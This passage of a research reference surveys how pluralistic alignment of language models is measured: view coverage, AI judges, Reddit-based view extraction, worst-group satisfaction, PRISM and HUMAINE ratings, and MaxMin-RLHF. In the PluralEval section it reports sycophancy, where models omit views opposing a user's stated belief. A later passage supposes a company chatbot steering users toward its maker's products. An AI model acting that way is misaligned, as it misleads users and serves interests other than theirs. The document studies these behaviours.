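| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
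| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.26. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first with the judge but seventh with people. The correlation is this reference's own calculation and does not appear in the paper. The squared rank differences add up to 62, so Spearman's formula for eight items gives 1 − (6 × 62)/(8 × 63) = 0.26.

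The same published scores show that the reported correlation of 0.88 depends little on the judge. Replacing one model's human score at a time with the judge's score gives an average correlation of about 0.89. Replacing it instead with the average of the other seven models' human scores, which contains no information about that model, gives about 0.91.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human scores. On these 15 questions, only o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differed reliably from the average model, so even a second group of people might rank the middle six differently. Much of the disagreement also comes from Claude, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. The judge's error on Claude (0.103) is about three quarters of the distance between the best and worst human scores, and the correlation among the other seven models is about 0.68. But a developer who uses the judge on a new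 model can't know in advance whether that model will be another exception.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest using the judge to draw up a shortlist and people to make the final comparison. The judge's shortlists are somewhat better than chance. Its top four includes three of the four models that people scored highest, compared with an average of two for a random four. Its top six includes five of the people's top six, compared with an average of 4.5 for a random six. The researchers also used the judge to score three newer models, and reported 0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro. There are no human ratings to check these scores against, and errors as large as those in the table could change the order.

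An AI judge's scores also depend on its instructions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to cover more views, reports results with a judge prompt modified to suit answers with several perspectives. It treats this as a separate setting from the original benchmark.

### Finding views in what people write

Researchers can find a population's views in existing text instead of asking people for ratings. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums, which deal with economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal conflict. Its method, PluralEval, splits each comment into single claims, groups claims that make the same point, and summarizes each group to produce a list of views. The researchers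 then ask a model to give several possible opinions on the thread's question in one reply. Another model decides which of the listed views the reply expresses, and the researchers use these matches to measure both coverage and validity.

The main experiment adds a sentence stating the user's belief. Coverage then falls, because models leave out views that oppose the user's. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the people they talk to. In a separate task, GPT-4.1 had to say which of two opinions was more popular in a thread about a personal conflict. Its accuracy fell from 77.4 to 71.2 percent when the user revealed a belief.

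OvertonBench would not detect this effect because it gives models only the question. The effect can also move coverage and satisfaction in opposite directions. If a user tells Model 3 that they hold view A and the model then drops the other two views, its coverage falls from 3/3 to 1/3 while that user's satisfaction rises from 0.6 to 1.

The matching step is a weak point. When a peer reviewer asked for evidence that it works, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the matching model's decisions, half of them matches. The people agreed with the model 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. In most of the errors, the matching model accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects every model equally, so comparisons between models still hold. But it may favor models that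 write vaguer opinions, since a vague statement is easier to match with several views. *DOCKET* uses a stricter rule: a judge labels each pair "same", "related", "opposing" or "different", and only "same" counts as a match.

The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had checked whether people see answers with higher PluralEval scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that a person would need to know all the views in the crowd to judge this. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each person only about their own view. PluralEval, though, can use arguments that people made unprompted by researchers, but only from Reddit users, who are not typical of the wider population.

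Other evidence gives reason for caution about any method that relies on a model to count views. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 arguments on 100 controversial topics from the debate website Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. They then mixed several arguments into one passage and asked models how many distinct opinions it contained. The models tended to overcount. A judge that overcounts in this way would treat paraphrases as separate views, which would distort the denominators of both coverage and validity.

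### Coverage over many answers

OvertonBench and PluralEval score one reply at a time. A model can also cover a range of views over many conversations, even if each reply contains only one. Model 2 gives one of the three views in any single answer, but it will almost certainly give all three over a hundred answers.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measure this coverage in book reviews. They take 1,000 human reviews of a book from the website Goodreads. Software converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near sentences with similar meanings, and then groups nearby sentences. Each group is an aspect of the book that readers comment on, such as the slow start or the author's other work. The researchers then measure how much of each review falls under each aspect and sort the reviews into five groups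 with similar mixtures. These five groups are called latent perspectives because the researchers infer them from the text instead of choosing them in advance.

Models covered most aspects but few perspectives. The second column in each pair below shows results for reviews the model wrote as one of 300 invented people.

| Model | Aspects, plain prompt | Aspects, invented people | Perspectives, plain prompt | Perspectives, invented people |
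| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 66% | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 98% | 29% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 92% | 32% | 38% |

Across all models and prompts, including tests with more random sampling, the models' reviews covered 28.5 to 51.6 percent of perspectives, while held-out human reviews covered 97.6 percent. Each book had five perspectives, and the models' reviews typically fell into one or two of them. Gemini's reviews mentioned nearly everything that readers talk about, but combined these points in much the same way each time. A list of topics can therefore make a model's writing look more varied than it is.

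The groups are only approximate. To test them, Majer and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 four sentences from one group and one from another. It picked out the odd one 72 to 95 percent of the time, depending on how they chose the sentences, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In one failure, the software had put a reader's praise in a different group from similar praise, because it sorted by topic and mixed up positive and negative opinions. This is a serious limitation for controversial questions, where two sentences can share nearly all their words but take opposite sides.

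In August 2026, Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, proposed a geometric version that does without groups. They place human and model texts in the same space of embeddings and set a radius, the median distance from a human text to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour. They then calculate two fractions:

geometric coverage = human texts with a model text within the radius / all human texts

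in-boundary rate = model texts with a human text within the radius / all model texts

The in-boundary rate corresponds to validity. In a small example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Its first two suggestions match three of the four human ones, so coverage is 3/4. Only those two of its three suggestions are close to a human one, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

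Yang and colleagues also calculated both fractions for a second sample of people, the same size as the model's sample. No finite sample covers everything, so these fractions are a more realistic target for the model than 1. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at two levels of randomness.

| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | In-boundary rate, models | In-boundary rate, people |
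| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses for a rope | 0.352 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Harry Potter stories | 0.467 | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.899 |

The models stayed within the human range more consistently than people did, but covered at most about half as much of it. Their texts clustered near what many people write, and the gap in coverage was widest for unusual responses. Making the models' output more random raised coverage of rope uses from 0.208 to 0.495 but lowered the in-boundary rate from 0.971 to 0.917, which shows why a tester needs both numbers. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

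These results depend on the radius. With a small radius, the models' stories covered 36 percent as much as people's did, and with a large one, 70 percent. A match is also weaker evidence of similarity for long texts. Two people and two AI judges checked pairs of texts and found 77 percent of the covered rope uses clearly similar to the nearest model text, compared with 23 percent of the uncovered ones. For the stories, only 32 percent of the covered pairs described similar events, compared with 11 percent of the uncovered pairs. The story comparison is also uneven, because the models wrote complete stories to a set length, while the human texts were passages that fans published for other fans.

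None of the three tasks asks for an opinion on a contested question. The method could suit such questions, but coverage would look too high if the embeddings placed opposite opinions close together. The second sample of people is the method's most transferable idea. OvertonBench has no equivalent, so nobody knows what score a well-informed person would get by writing an answer meant to represent everyone. A score of 0.4 may be closer to the best anyone could do than to 1.

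### Why a neutral answer can have low coverage

Companies that want to avoid accusations of political bias usually aim for neutrality, which is a different goal from coverage. A model that declines to discuss gun control favours neither side, but its answer covers no views. If it instead explains four left-wing positions and one right-wing position, the answer covers five views but leans left.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with Model Slant, a dataset in which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had Americans judge whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Seven models and 15 questions appear in both. Models that people saw as more neutral tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41. The model with the highest coverage on the political questions, o4-mini, was the second most slanted in the full Model Slant ranking.

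Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off. If coverage and neutrality were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The result is better evidence that the two measures differ than that improving one harms the other. The two Llama models also suggest that the measures differ. Meta says Llama 4 gives answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but Llama 4's coverage was slightly lower, by an amount within the margin of error.

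*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) brings neutrality closer to coverage by defining a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides of an issue both approve of. It groups people by their position on the issue instead of by party. A refusal with no slant still fails this test if neither side likes it. The study needed new data because PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts and Community Alignment has no political prompts.

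Developers' own tests mostly check for equal treatment. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and others worded to favour the left or the right. An AI judge looks for five faults in the replies: stating political opinions as the model's own, presenting one side more fully than another, amplifying the user's charged language, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing to engage without good reason. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) uses pairs of prompts that request the same task from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. An AI judge checks whether the model put equal effort into both, whether it acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether it refused.

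Both tests measure something related to coverage, since they penalise answers that neglect the other side. But neither starts from a list of the views people hold or asks those people whether an answer represents them. A model could do well on Anthropic's main criterion by writing two equally good essays, one for gun control and one against. But participants in OvertonBench held six distinct views on gun control, and some might not recognise their own in either essay.

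Coverage measures count a view as either present or absent, so an answer can give one view three paragraphs and another a single sentence and still count as covering both. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) therefore measures how much emphasis a model gives each argument and whether that emphasis favours one side. It does not treat all unequal emphasis as a fault, because stronger arguments may deserve more.

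## How do researchers measure whether minorities are satisfied?

An answer can cover a person's view and still leave them dissatisfied, perhaps because it gives more space to views they reject. To measure satisfaction, researchers have to collect ratings and then decide how to combine those of different groups. Every method of combining them requires a judgment about how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

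### Four ways to combine satisfaction

Suppose a population has K groups. Let S₁ to S_K be each group's average satisfaction with a model, and w₁ to w_K each group's share of the population. Four common measures are:

average satisfaction = w₁S₁ + … + w_K S_K

worst-group satisfaction = the smallest of S₁, …, S_K

gap = the largest of S₁, …, S_K − the smallest

Nash product = S₁^w₁ × … × S_K^w_K

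In the three-model example, the groups are the 60 people who hold view A, the 30 who hold B and the 10 who hold C.

| Model | Satisfaction of A, B, C | Average | Worst group | Gap | Nash product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 (always view A) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 (one view at random) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Model 3 (all three views) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |

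Model 3 comes first or ties for first on every measure, but this depends on the assumption that people rate an answer with all three views at 0.6. If they rated it at 0.3, Model 3 would have the lowest average and a lower Nash product than Model 2, though it would still come first on the worst group's score and the gap.

A gain of 0.1 raises the average by the same amount whoever receives it, so gains for a large group can offset any loss to a small one. This is why Model 1 ties with Model 3 even though Model 1 gives 40 people nothing.

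Worst-group satisfaction gives priority to the people a model serves least well, but it can let a tiny group decide for everyone. Suppose answer X gives 99 people a satisfaction of 0.9 and one person 0.4, while answer Y gives the 99 people 0.5 and the one person 0.45. If that person counts as a group, the worst-group rule picks Y, even though that person gains 0.05 and the other 99 lose 0.4 each. If the researcher puts all 100 people in one group, the rule picks X.

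The satisfaction gap between groups measures only inequality, not how satisfied people are. A model that gives everyone a satisfaction score of 0.1 has a perfect gap of 0. A developer can also close the gap by making answers worse for the best-served group without improving them for anyone else.

The Nash product is a compromise, named after the mathematician John Nash, who used a product of this kind to analyse bargaining. It differs from Nash learning, the training method described earlier. It measures gains proportionally, so raising a group from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising an equally large group from 0.4 to 0.8. In the example with 99 people and one, X wins by 0.89 to 0.50. But if X gave that one person exactly 0, its product would be 0 and Y would win. The result can therefore depend heavily on what counts as zero satisfaction.

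The differences are clearest when a model can give only one view at a time and the developer chooses how often it gives each. Always giving view A produces the highest average. Giving each view a third of the time is best for the worst-served group. The Nash product is highest when the model gives the views 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, as Model 2 does. So in this case, a developer who maximised the Nash product would also match the survey perfectly.

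Most of these measures need ratings because researchers cannot identify who is worst off from pairwise votes, as Shirali and colleagues showed. Researchers must also assume that people use the rating scale similarly.

### Who rates the models in PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings that researchers can trace to individual people. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries. Samples from the United States and Britain roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies and set quotas so that no region dominated. The full sample still over-represents white, Western and educated people.

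Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a model to behave. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered each conversation's opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without displaying the number. A code links every rating to the participant's survey answers.

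Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to test how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew a small panel of people, found the model that the panel rated highest on average, and imagined that everyone had to use it. They measured the wider population's satisfaction by the average rating people gave that model and by how often they rated it highest among the models they saw. Some panels were representative samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all at least 45 years old.

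Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population rated lower, because a few people's tastes are a less reliable guide to everyone's. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that left people outside that group less satisfied. For the US population as a whole, panels of 100 men did worse than representative panels of the same size.

Average satisfaction can rise even when minorities are less satisfied. Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to pick better models for the US population as a whole than representative panels did, but their models were worse for people who are not white than those the representative panels picked. A developer who looked only at the average would prefer the white panels.

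Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time, although they saw it alongside at most three others. The share could only be lower if they chose from all 21 models. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone's preferences.

The ranking is out of date because the models are from 2023, and they had instructions to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer. Two people may also mean different things by the same position on the slider. A high rating does not necessarily mean that the answer did the person any good.

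### Do rankings change with age, ethnicity or politics?

PRISM has too few people from most groups to rank models reliably for those groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents a much larger study, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The study had recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. All three researchers work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research.

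Participants chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four specific qualities and overall. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's general strength, plus an adjustment for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. They weighted the results to match census data.

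Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the overall winner, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. To measure how much groups differ, Petrova and colleagues calculated the average distance between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank.

| Voters grouped by | Average change in a model's rank |
| --- | --- |
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

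Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the youngest group and tenth in the oldest. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries. Older people declared more ties overall, 12.5 percent compared with 9.7 percent for the youngest group.

These shifts have more than one possible cause. Participants chose their own subjects, so older people may have ranked Magistral lower because they asked about different things rather than because they want different answers to the same question. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to tell apart, so a small difference in votes could move one of them several places. Because the statistical model simply adds the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, it would also miss a preference found only among, say, older Black conservatives.

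The small effect of politics may reflect what people talked about. An AI judge classified 71.5 percent of the conversations as requests for information, and the most common topic was health. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, people declared a tie 65 percent of the time. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out these differences, and recommend separate tests on sensitive topics.

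Prolific also publishes the results as a ranking on its *Leaderboards* page, where visitors can compare models for each of the 22 groups. The ranking shows which models a group prefers, but not how satisfied the group is. People over 55, for example, could rank the 28 models the same way whether they were happy with all of them or none of them.

### Training for the worst-served group

Researchers have also used worst-group satisfaction as a goal for training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, began with a proof that standard training cannot fully serve a minority with distinctive preferences. A single reward model learns a blend of all the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the votes. They compared the language model trained on this blend with one trained for a particular group alone, and showed that the group's loss has a minimum size:

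loss to the group ≥ constant × distinctiveness of its preferences × (1 − its share of the votes)

The constant depends on technical features of the training, and the result applies to a group whose preferences stand out from the others'. The group's minimum loss is 1.8 times as large when it has a tenth of the votes as when it has half. More data from the same mix of people would not remove the loss, because the blend would stay the same.

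Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, first trains a separate reward model for each group. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, an algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their votes, retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. MaxMin-RLHF then trains one language model. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

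In a small test with film reviews, 80 percent of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences don't conflict.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and two groups of simulated users with different preferences. The first two columns below show how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last two show how often the trained language model's answers beat the original Tulu2-7B's, judged by each group's preferences.

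| Training method and ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Standard, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Standard, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Standard, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

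Once the majority was twice as large as the minority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than chance. After standard training, the minority liked the model's answers less than the original model's. MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate to 60 percent with no visible loss for the majority.

Chakraborty and colleagues found the same pattern with two other pairs of groups. When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the minority's win rate was about 10 points higher with their method than with standard training. But GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results, and the test had only 50 prompts, so chance alone could easily move a single win rate by several points. The study is good evidence that a single reward model can fail a minority, but weaker evidence about how much real people would gain.

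Later work found several problems with training on the lowest score alone. The worst-served group may also be rare in the data, which leaves few votes from which to learn its reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this with a representation of preferences that the groups share. Focusing on one group can also harm the rest. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) therefore proposes a compromise between the average and the worst case, where "loss" is the training error on a group's preferences:

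combined loss = (1 − χ) × average loss over the groups + χ × loss of the worst group

Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary training on the average, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-group rule. The formula does not determine the right value, so the developer has to decide how much everyone else should give up for the worst-served group.

Another approach gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far, without ignoring the others. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared this adaptive weighting with training on the groups' lowest, average or highest reward. Adaptive weighting served the worst-off group better than training on the average did, with similar or better equality between groups. Training on the highest reward could raise the average score while the worst-off group's score collapsed.

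*APPA* (2026) measured how well models matched different groups' answers to survey questions, and scored them on a fairness index where 1 means that every group fares equally well. Before training, the models already scored about 0.94 on the index, although their match with the worst-served group was only 0.66 to 0.72. Measuring only the gap between groups would therefore have missed the poor results for some people. Adaptive weighting raised the match with the worst-served group to between 0.81 and 0.84. Training on the lowest group's reward produced similar equality, but usually a lower match with the worst-served group than adaptive weighting did.

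Aiming directly at the worst-served group can help it less, possibly because a method that uses only the lowest reward at each step discards what the model could learn from the other groups' feedback, including preferences that all the groups share.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) supports the basic criticism of averaging. In a controlled experiment, it found that learning rewards separately for each group narrowed the gaps between groups and improved accuracy. The paper adds that the problem may be worse for AI agents, which use a reward model to guide a series of decisions and so could disregard the same minority at every step.

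Raising the worst-served group's satisfaction is also a different aim from representing disagreement, because a bland answer that everyone finds tolerable could score well on the worst-group measure without expressing anyone's view. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers who pursue both aims report any loss of coverage or survey match along with the gain in satisfaction.

### What happens when one group's ratings train the model

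Most of the training studies above rely on simulated users or survey answers. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected new ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five prompts about gender, each with a model's answer, and rated every answer from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 different answers. The researchers used a model without safety training so that people would see some bad answers.

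An average of about three people rated each answer, and they gave different scores in 85 percent of cases. Some of the disagreement followed group lines:

- Men rated answers 18 percent less toxic than women did.
- Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated them 41 percent less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

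These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, which normally estimates changes in odds, so they probably do not mean that the ratings themselves differed by 18 or 44 percent. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, agreement within groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average satisfaction can therefore hide dissatisfied people within a group as well as dissatisfied groups within the population.

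Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on the ratings of one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. An AI judge scored the models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than models trained on Black participants'. The effects were specific to the quality being rated, so training on women's toxicity ratings did not change emotional awareness.

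The experiment establishes that the choice of annotators changes a model's behaviour, but it does not measure whether any group was more satisfied afterwards. Nobody asked Black participants whether they preferred the model trained on their own ratings. The results also do not show that white or liberal annotators produce better models. Black and conservative participants had found more of the original answers emotionally aware, so their ratings called for less change in the model, and the AI judge then applied one standard to every model.

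A further experiment compared ways of handling disagreement before training. The table shows how far each one lowered the AI judge's toxicity score.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

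Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than using the majority's rating. Part of the advantage could come from having more data. The strictest method had especially little data, because people fully agreed on only about 15 percent of the answers. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves only one rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that majority voting does harm mainly by removing the influence of people who disagree. For example, if two people rate an answer 2 for toxicity and one rates it 5, the average is 3, while the majority's rating is 2.

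More detailed ratings also helped, as toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale but by only 0.198 when the researchers collapsed the scale to agree or disagree. Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives can improve safety rather than compete with it. Their evidence covers only one kind of safety, on prompts about gender, in two wealthy Western countries.

### Does one model have to satisfy everyone?

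The measures so far score one model at a time, but people can often choose between several. Suppose three companies each offer a model that gives only one view: A, B or C. Each model leaves at least one group with a satisfaction of 0, the lowest possible worst-group score. But if all hundred people pick the model that shares their view, everyone's satisfaction is 1, compared with 0.6 under Model 3.

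A measure of the whole market would first find the best available model for each group, and then the group whose best option is worst:

market's worst-group satisfaction = smallest over groups of (largest over models of the group's satisfaction)

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a ranking's single winner with a mixture of models, each assigned a probability. The method scores the mixture by its lowest win rate across all groups and opponents. This score cannot exceed 50 percent, because the opponent could be an identical mixture.

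Suppose 80 percent of users are in a group that prefers model X to model Y by 70 votes to 30, and the other 20 percent prefer Y by 80 to 20. X wins 60 percent of all votes, so an ordinary ranking puts it first, although it wins only 20 percent in the smaller group. A mixture that uses X 40 percent of the time and Y 60 percent of the time wins at least 38 percent of the votes in each group against either model. This protects the minority, but the larger group now gets its preferred model only 40 percent of the time. Khalaf and colleagues control this trade-off with a setting that runs from 0, where groups count in proportion to their size, to 1, where only the worst-served group counts.

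Researchers applied the method to votes from Arena, grouped by the language of the prompt. An ordinary mixture contained only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Putting full weight on the worst-served group added DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. This raised the lowest group win rate on held-out votes and slightly reduced the win rate in the best-served groups. The results were similar for HUMAINE, with people grouped by ethnicity.

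A lottery assigns models without regard to who is asking, so it doesn't make full use of the variety on the market. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when users choose for themselves. It also drops the assumption that companies want to serve their users. A drug manufacturer's medical chatbot, for example, might favour the company's own products. In the paper's mathematical model, each company commits to how its chatbot will behave, and each user then picks the chatbot most useful to them and acts on its advice.

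The main result applies when companies can tailor their chatbots to each user. It assumes that each company's interests divide into a separate part for each user, and that some positively weighted combination of the companies' interests in a user adds up to that user's own interests, even if no single company shares them. Under these conditions, every stable outcome of the competition serves each user nearly as well as a perfectly aligned chatbot with all the companies' information could.

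The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a user gets less than this. Any company could win that user over by offering the better chatbot, so if no company wants to, the change must benefit none of them. But the user's interests are a positive combination of the companies' interests, so a change that helps the user must benefit at least one company, and that company would make the offer.

The argument fails if each company must offer everyone the same chatbot, because helping one user may change what another user does. Collina and colleagues give an example with one company and two users. One of two equally likely options is correct, and only the company's chatbot has access to the answer. A user gets 1 for choosing correctly, 0 for choosing wrongly and 2/3 for opting out, so a user without information opts out. The company gets 1/4 if the first user chooses correctly, 1/6 if the first user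 opts out, and 1/2 if the second user opts out.

| What the chatbot reveals | Company gets | First user gets | Second user gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer, to both users | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The answer, to the first user only | 3/4 | 1 | 2/3 |

If the company offers everyone the same chatbot, it does best by revealing nothing, and the first user suffers because of the company's interest in the second. If it can treat the two users differently, it tells the first user the answer. The second user still gets no help, and would need a rival company that gains from helping.

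Collina and colleagues tested their condition on OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. The more members of a group gave an answer, the more useful the researchers counted it to that group. Weighted combinations of several models matched the groups' opinions better than any single model did, and the match improved as they added models. The hardest groups to match in each comparison still had errors 5 to 20 percent above the average. Among political groups, the hardest to match were always people who call themselves very conservative.

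This is only a partial test of the theory. The models were not competing for users, and the researchers measured average errors, while the theorem depends on the largest error. A weighted combination of models can also match a group that no single model suits, but a person usually uses one model at a time, so the market measure defined above is stricter than this test.

Choice also helps minorities only if the available models differ in ways that matter to them. Zhang and colleagues got similar answers from 21 models, and all eight models in OvertonBench failed to cover some of the same views, which suggests that models often do not differ in these ways.

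## Which measures need demographic data, and what can be done without it?

A tester must decide what the groups are and who belongs to each before calculating worst-group satisfaction. Most studies use demographic labels such as age, sex, ethnicity or political party. Other measures need different information, such as several judgments from the same person or several people's judgments of the same item.

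| Measure | Group labels | Several judgments per person | Several people per item | Least detailed record that will do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate | No | No | No | Total wins and losses |
| Average satisfaction | No | No | No | Total of all ratings |
| Distortion | No | No | Yes | Total ratings for each candidate answer |
| Survey match, whole population | No | No | Yes | Share choosing each option |
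| Survey match, by group | Yes | No | Yes | Each group's share choosing each option |
| Coverage, from written comments | No | No | Yes | The comments |
| Coverage, from opinion clusters | No | Yes | Yes | Each person's votes and ratings |
| Worst-group satisfaction, gap, Nash product | Yes | No | No | Each group's size and average rating |
| Pairwise calibration | No | No | Yes | Vote totals for each pair |
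| Latent preference types | No | Yes | No | Each person's votes |
| Satisfaction of the least satisfied tenth | No | Yes | No | Each person's ratings |

A "no" in the first column means the formula does not use demographic labels. Pollsters still use these labels to weight a sample so that it resembles the population.

### What labels cost

Dividing people into groups leaves fewer people in each. If a share p of n randomly chosen people like an answer, the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to fall from the true figure, is

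standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for a share near one half is 7 percentage points with 50 people and 1.6 points with 1,000. Pollsters usually report a margin of error, which is about twice the standard error. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for a poll of 3,488 Americans. Comparisons between groups are noisier, so with 50 people in each of two groups, satisfaction rates would have to differ by about 20 points to stand out clearly from chance.

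Combining demographic labels quickly makes groups small. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three party affiliations make 120 combinations. A sample of 1,000 would average about eight people per combination, so a percentage estimated for one of them would have a standard error of about 17 points.

Noise also makes the worst-served group look worse off than it is. Suppose that 70 percent of people in every group are satisfied, and a tester surveys 50 people per group. The lowest group's satisfaction rate will average about 62 percent with five groups and about 58 percent with 20. Dividing people into more groups therefore tends to lower the worst-group score even if nobody is treated differently.

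Labels also make people easier to identify. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, counted how many respondents in a public Pew file had a unique combination of characteristics. Four demographic fields singled out 0.1 percent of them, and all 15 fields singled out 95 percent. Eight survey answers singled out 18 percent on their own and 90 percent when combined with the four fields. Someone who already knew those facts about a participant could find the rest of that person's answers, even though the record doesn't contain a name.

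In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research under legal safeguards. Age, sex and income are not on the list, although they are still personal data. Because Article 9 covers political opinions, it still applies to a record of someone's views on gun control after a tester deletes the demographic labels, if anyone can work out whose record it is.

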